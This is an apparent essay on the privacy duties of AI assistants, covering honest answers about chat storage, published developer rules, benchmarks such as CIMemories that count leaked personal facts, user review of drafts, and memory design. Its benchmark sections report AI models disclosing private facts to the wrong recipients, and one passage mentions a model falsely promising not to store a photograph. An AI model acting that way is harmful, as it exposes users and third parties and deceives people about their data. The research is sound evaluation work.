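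| Duty | Who would support it, and why | What the model can do | What only the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in no more than the task needs | Access theorists, because nobody can later read what nobody recorded. Republicans, because the company gains less power | Leave irrelevant files unopened | Limit which files and accounts the model can open |
| Do not carry facts from one setting to another | Nissenbaum, because the new recipient may break the norms under which the user shared the fact | Leave the fact out of messages where it does not belong | Store memories from different settings separately |
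| Do not encourage disclosure through false intimacy | Menges, because a person who confides under a pretence may not be the right kind of source | Avoid inventing a past or a friendship | Stop training the model to prolong personal chats |
| Do not suggest that nobody else can read the chat | Control theorists, because the user cannot make an informed choice. Access theorists, because the user may lose privacy to an unexpected reader | Say what it knows about storage and admit what it does not | Decide who can read the chat and for how long, and tell the model |

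An AI assistant should take in only the personal information its task needs, even if that means asking more questions. If someone asks about shaky hands in the morning, the model should find out how much they drink and when they last had a drink, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous, but it doesn't need their sister's name. An agent with access to an inbox may not know what an email says until it opens it. But if it is booking a holiday, it can search for the airline's confirmation instead of reading everything, which avoids opening unrelated private mail such as a letter from a liver clinic.

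Elliott and Soifer would also have a reason to keep facts in the settings where they were shared, since an assistant that writes on someone's behalf can spoil a carefully built persona in one sentence.

False intimacy is difficult to define. Cao and colleagues' participants said they shared more with a chatbot that seemed empathetic, and talking to one may help a grieving person. A model can use a gentle tone without lying, but it deceives the user if it claims to have lost its own father, and this is worse if it then asks for another secret. A rough test is whether users would still be glad they shared so much if they knew how the model produced its replies and where the text went. Many users of companion apps know they are talking to software and enjoy the fiction. A character can reasonably stay in role when they ask about its feelings, but not when they ask who can see their photographs.

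### "Is this just between us?"

Suppose the writer pastes the page about drinking into a commercial chatbot and asks, "Is this just between us?"

When someone asks a chatbot whether a conversation will stay private, the true answer is that other people could find out what they wrote. The company may store the chat, let staff read it if software flags it, or hand it to a court. A reassuring reply such as "Of course. This is a safe space, and I would never tell anyone" might encourage the person to keep talking. It is partly true, since the chatbot will not tell the neighbours, but it leaves out the ways others could see the chat.

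An answer like "Your privacy is important to us. Please see our privacy policy for details" is evasive. Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to type the next sentence, and the user may even take it as a yes.

An accurate answer could still be fairly short:

> "This chat isn't completely private. I won't tell anyone you know, but the company that runs me stores it. Its staff can read chats in some cases, such as when software flags a possible danger, and a court could order the company to hand them over. I can't see how long it will keep yours, but you may find that in your data settings. You can leave out names and still get useful help. Have you had the shakes today?"

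The right wording depends on the product. If the writer's employer provides the account, Anthropic's privacy policy does not cover what the writer types, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. In that case, the chatbot should mention that the employer may have access. If the writer is a teenager whose parent has linked their accounts, the chatbot should mention the alerts a parent can receive. A model running on the writer's own computer could be more reassuring, though it could not rule out that another program was copying the text.

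The main objection to the accurate answer is that it may frighten people away. Someone who has told nobody else about their drinking might close the window and never get medical advice, even though a person would probably never have read the chat. This is a good reason to keep the warning brief and go straight back to helping, but a weaker reason to mislead someone who asks directly, because the people most likely to ask are those for whom the answer matters. The chatbot also should not exaggerate by saying "Anyone could be reading this."

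Most users never ask who can see their conversations. A warning before every personal reply would be tiresome, and people would soon ignore it. But if a user writes, "I can say this because nobody will ever see it," the chatbot has clear evidence that the user is mistaken and should correct them.

A model can accurately answer questions about how chats are stored and reviewed only if it has the facts. It generally can't inspect its operator's servers, and any policy it learned about in training may have changed since. The operator can solve most of this problem by putting the current rules into the instructions the model receives before each chat.

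### The developers' written rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The company announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America reported that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations.

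According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under OpenAI's Model Spec a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should consider whether a remembered fact might be out of date, easy to misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If users ask how it used information about them, it should answer fully and correctly.

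OpenAI also says that a model must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. A model following this rule would not have promised one of Ma and colleagues' interviewees that it would not store her photograph.

The Model Spec mentions contextual integrity by name. In its example, a woman who has told the model she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Few people would disagree, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases.

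The case is harder if the woman asks for an email explaining why she cannot travel in March. The pregnancy is now relevant, and an email that omits it may not persuade anybody, but she may not have told her manager. OpenAI generally advises stating the assumption or asking when a case is unclear or sensitive. That seems right here, since asking her takes a few seconds and she cannot take back a sent email.

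Anthropic's rules for Claude leave more to the model's judgement. The January 2026 text of *Claude's constitution* includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not use it to collect data illegally from the people it is talking to. Anthropic also counts technically true statements as dishonest if they create a false impression. That would rule out the evasive answer if it was meant to sound like a yes.

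OpenAI and Anthropic both limit surveillance. The *Model Spec* (2025) lists mass surveillance among the uses that OpenAI will not allow. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps these prohibitions, and that its highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, forbids customers to share personal information without consent or to access private data unlawfully. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025) cites a September 2025 Semafor report that Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for some kinds of police surveillance.

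A man might ask an assistant to use his ex-girlfriend's photographs to work out where she now lives, saying that he wants to return her post. A ban on mass surveillance does not cover this request, because he is watching only one person. The assistant can't check his story. Instead of finding her address, it could offer to help him write to her or suggest that he send the post through a mutual friend. This would barely inconvenience an honest man, without giving a stalker her address.

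### Counting inappropriate disclosures

OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To measure how well they follow it, OpenAI gives a second model the Model Spec, a conversation and a description of what counts as compliance. The second model scores the first model's reply from 1 to 7 five times, and OpenAI converts the median score into a pass or a fail. Tests based on contextual integrity are narrower. Researchers give a model private facts and a task, then count how many of the facts it reveals to the wrong person.

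ConfAIde, an early test of this kind from 2024, has four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, models only rate how sensitive information is. At the highest, they write notes on a meeting that included discussion of something one attendee must not find out. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time.

PrivacyLens, from later that year, tested agents that could look things up before they wrote. In one case, an agent read John's calendar to answer an email from his manager, and told the manager that John was "talking to a few companies about switching jobs". Yijia Shao and colleagues, who designed the test, found that models often answered questions about privacy norms correctly but broke the same norms when they acted.

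Both tests mostly involved one secret at a time, whereas a chatbot's memory may hold hundreds of facts. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used 10 invented people with an average of 147 facts each, such as their debts, illnesses and legal troubles. In each of about 46 tasks per person, a model received all the facts about that person and had to write a message on their behalf, for example to a landlord or a loan officer. On average, the model needed to share about seven facts and withhold about 84. The researchers considered the rest ambiguous and didn't score them.

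They then measured what share of the sensitive facts the model ever revealed in the wrong message and what share of the necessary facts it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
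| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least personal information, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. Some of the leaks were absurd. One loan application mentioned that the applicant's weight had dropped from 102 kg to 85 kg, and a message to a landlord about a lease disclosed that the tenant had lost their nursing licence.

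In the first column, a fact counted as leaked if it appeared in even one draft where it did not belong. Each model wrote five drafts for every task, and an average fact had roughly 130 chances to leak. Even a 0.2% chance of leaking in each draft becomes about 23% over 130 drafts, so the column does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. With a single draft per task, GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The higher numbers are therefore more relevant to people who use an assistant every day, although they send only one draft of each message.

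Models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14.3% of the financial facts the office didn't need. Similarly, an assistant might correctly tell a user's doctor about the user's drinking, but also include what the user's sister said about it.

These scores may be too harsh, because the people were fictional and the models were told that the memories "should be considered" when they wrote the message, which may have encouraged them to share too much. The scores may also be too lenient, because the program that counted leaks did not count hints or partial disclosures. GPT-5 decided which facts were appropriate to share, which may have given it an advantage over the other models. It judged from the point of view of people with strong, moderate and weak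 concerns about privacy, and the test scored only cases on which all three agreed, so it leaves out the most debatable ones. All eight models are now old, and OpenAI planned to remove o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026, so the scores should not be taken as a measure of current assistants.

Later tests cover other ways memory can go wrong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models hold back a user's stored preferences when these do not suit the recipient. For example, someone who likes jokes in their chats probably does not want them in a letter to a court. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) deals with risks that build up across separate sessions. An assistant that was never told a diagnosis could still reveal it by combining an appointment from one chat with a medicine from another.

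### What improves the scores

In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 leaked less personal information under the strictest instructions, which were to put privacy above everything else and include only what was essential, but it also left out more of the necessary facts. Larger models in the Qwen-3 family did better up to a point, and then the improvement levelled off. Reasoning before answering helped more. Of two versions of one Qwen-3 model, the one that reasoned leaked less and was about as useful.

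In a 2025 paper, Guangchen Lan and colleagues combined reasoning with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs. They trained models on about 700 invented examples, and the models disclosed less while still doing their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test, which suggests the models hadn't just learned to pass one test. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) is another attempt to train agents to respect contextual privacy.

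Other training can have the opposite effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) on harmless material can make it worse at keeping personal facts in the settings where they belong. A model fine-tuned to be more helpful may mention the user's inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked. A business that fine-tunes a model should therefore retest the model's discretion, even if the new training data has nothing to do with privacy.

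### Whether users catch the leaks

One safeguard is to let users read a message before the assistant sends it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested how well this works in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. They gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six situations, such as updating colleagues on Slack or answering a mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message, then read one by an AI agent and said which they preferred. Every AI message contained something sensitive, such as the user's money troubles or a therapist's notes on a patient's recovery. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

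Almost half of the participants (48.0%) preferred the AI's message to their own draft or thought both were good. Afterwards, the researchers pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them. Based on these ratings, the participants' own drafts had a harmful disclosure rate of 15.7%. The rate would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the AI's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the AI's.

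Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, more discreet draft and gave privacy as a reason. The others mostly mentioned qualities such as tone and catchy wording. Some avoided a leak only because they disliked the AI's style.

The researchers chose messages that leaked personal details, so the study does not measure how often agents leak them. The details were also invented, and people might read more carefully if the money troubles were their own. But participants had only one message to check, and someone who approves 30 a day will probably read them less carefully. The study suggests that an approval button gives weak protection unless the assistant also points out what to look for. A note such as "This tells your whole team that you are behind on your rent" would take a second to read.

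### What a model cannot do for its users

A model can't delete a company's logs, block reviewers from reading a chat or change how long the chat stays on a server. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists purposes for which the company may use personal data, including research, fixing errors, enforcing its terms and training models on de-identified data. Claude's discretion in a chat doesn't affect these uses. Strict limits on staff access also wouldn't help a user whose assistant had told their boss about their drinking.

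The operator also chooses the defaults. If a company turns memory and training on for everyone, a user who has never opened the settings has hardly chosen either. The company could instead leave both off, or ask about each one the first time it becomes relevant.

Operators can also decide which facts reach the model. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a filter outside the model that limits which memories it receives, depending on the audience. A model writing to someone's employer cannot leak that person's medical history if it never receives it. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, proposes a related approach that sorts the same memories by subject, or into a two-level tree, without changing the model.

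Both ideas are promising because they do not depend on the model making the right decision every time. But a fixed barrier can also block necessary information. For example, a sick leave request to an employer needs one medical fact. The operator would have to let the user release that fact for that message, which brings back some of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Agents that act without supervision need further limits. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, can use only the apps that a user connects. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company says that users can set their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. Unlike a person approving messages, the check isn't subject to fatigue, but it could still miss a disclosure that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the recipient.

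### Remembering and forgetting

People have good reasons to want an assistant with a memory. An assistant that remembers what a user said about their drinking can warn them about a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol. If it forgets everything, the user has to retell a painful story each time or do without the warning.

The risk of leaks grows as an assistant stores more personal information. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful facts in GPT-5's memory the same and added facts that it should not share. As they added more, GPT-5 leaked more, and its messages became no more complete.

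Old memories can also do harm without anyone noticing. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how an instruction to find only peer-reviewed work hid useful research for months, unnoticed because a missing result does not look like an error. It also cites an Anthropic report in which two models played the game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. They were different models, so the files may not explain the difference, but a larger memory did not guarantee a better result.

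*PersistBench* (2026) treats when a model should forget as a testable question. Until there are better answers, it makes sense for assistants to remember harmless preferences by default, but to ask before saving anything about a person's health, sex life, money or legal troubles. Revealing a sensitive fact is a more serious mistake than forgetting it, because the user can tell the assistant again but can't make an employer forget. Under this default, some people would miss a useful warning about a medicine, so the assistant should explain that risk when it asks.

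### Keeping a confidence and warning of danger

Suppose the writer adds that, after a few drinks, they sometimes think about hurting their former husband. The model could urge the writer to get help and give them the number of a crisis line. It might also be able to alert the operator's staff, or even contact the police or the former husband.

The case for alerting somebody is that a life may depend on it. The husband has not agreed to take a risk for the sake of his former wife's privacy. Contextual integrity allows for the disclosure, since even medical confidentiality has exceptions for serious danger. The model may also be better able to judge the danger than a simple classifier, because it can read the whole conversation and ask whether the writer has a plan.

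One argument against reporting is that most people who write such things never act on them. If they learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it and lose the only conversation that might have calmed them down. A model also can't verify who is typing, so someone could use another person's account to send the police to that person's door.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. It also asks Claude to treat reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation as practically ruled out, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. That seems right for now. If a report is necessary, a person at the company should decide on it under a published policy, with someone accountable for mistakes.

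An AI assistant should not promise secrecy. Many therapists explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment starts, and an assistant could do the same when a conversation turns to violence. A few dangerous people would then say less, and the company might fail to identify them. But companies already say publicly that they refer threats to the police, so an assistant that hid this would mostly deceive people who had not read the news.

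### The people whom users describe

The writer's page mentions a sister, who has no account with the company and so no settings to change. If the writer asks how to tell her about the drinking, the model needs some information about her, perhaps including that their father drank himself to death and that she still can't talk about it.

A model would be unreasonable to refuse a user advice about their sister. People have always discussed their relatives with friends, and they could hardly get advice about a relationship otherwise. The sister might mind, but her wish not to be discussed does not outweigh the user's need for help.

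The sister has a stronger privacy claim against later uses of what the writer tells the model. Giving advice doesn't require saving a profile of her, guessing at her mental health, or mentioning their father in a message to a cousin. On Nissenbaum's view, asking for advice about one's sister is an ordinary flow of information, while each of these uses creates a new flow. The same distinction applies to an agent that can open the writer's inbox. It may summarise an email from the sister for the writer, since she meant the writer to read it, but it should not repeat to anyone else what she said about her marriage.

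KIberblick advises workplaces to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory. That is sensible in an office, but it would be too strict for a woman who is recording her partner's threats in case she needs to go to court. She needs the dates and his exact words, even though he would not want them kept. An assistant that protected his privacy by forgetting them would be helping him against her. It should keep the record if she asks, and warn her that he may be able to read it if he knows her password.
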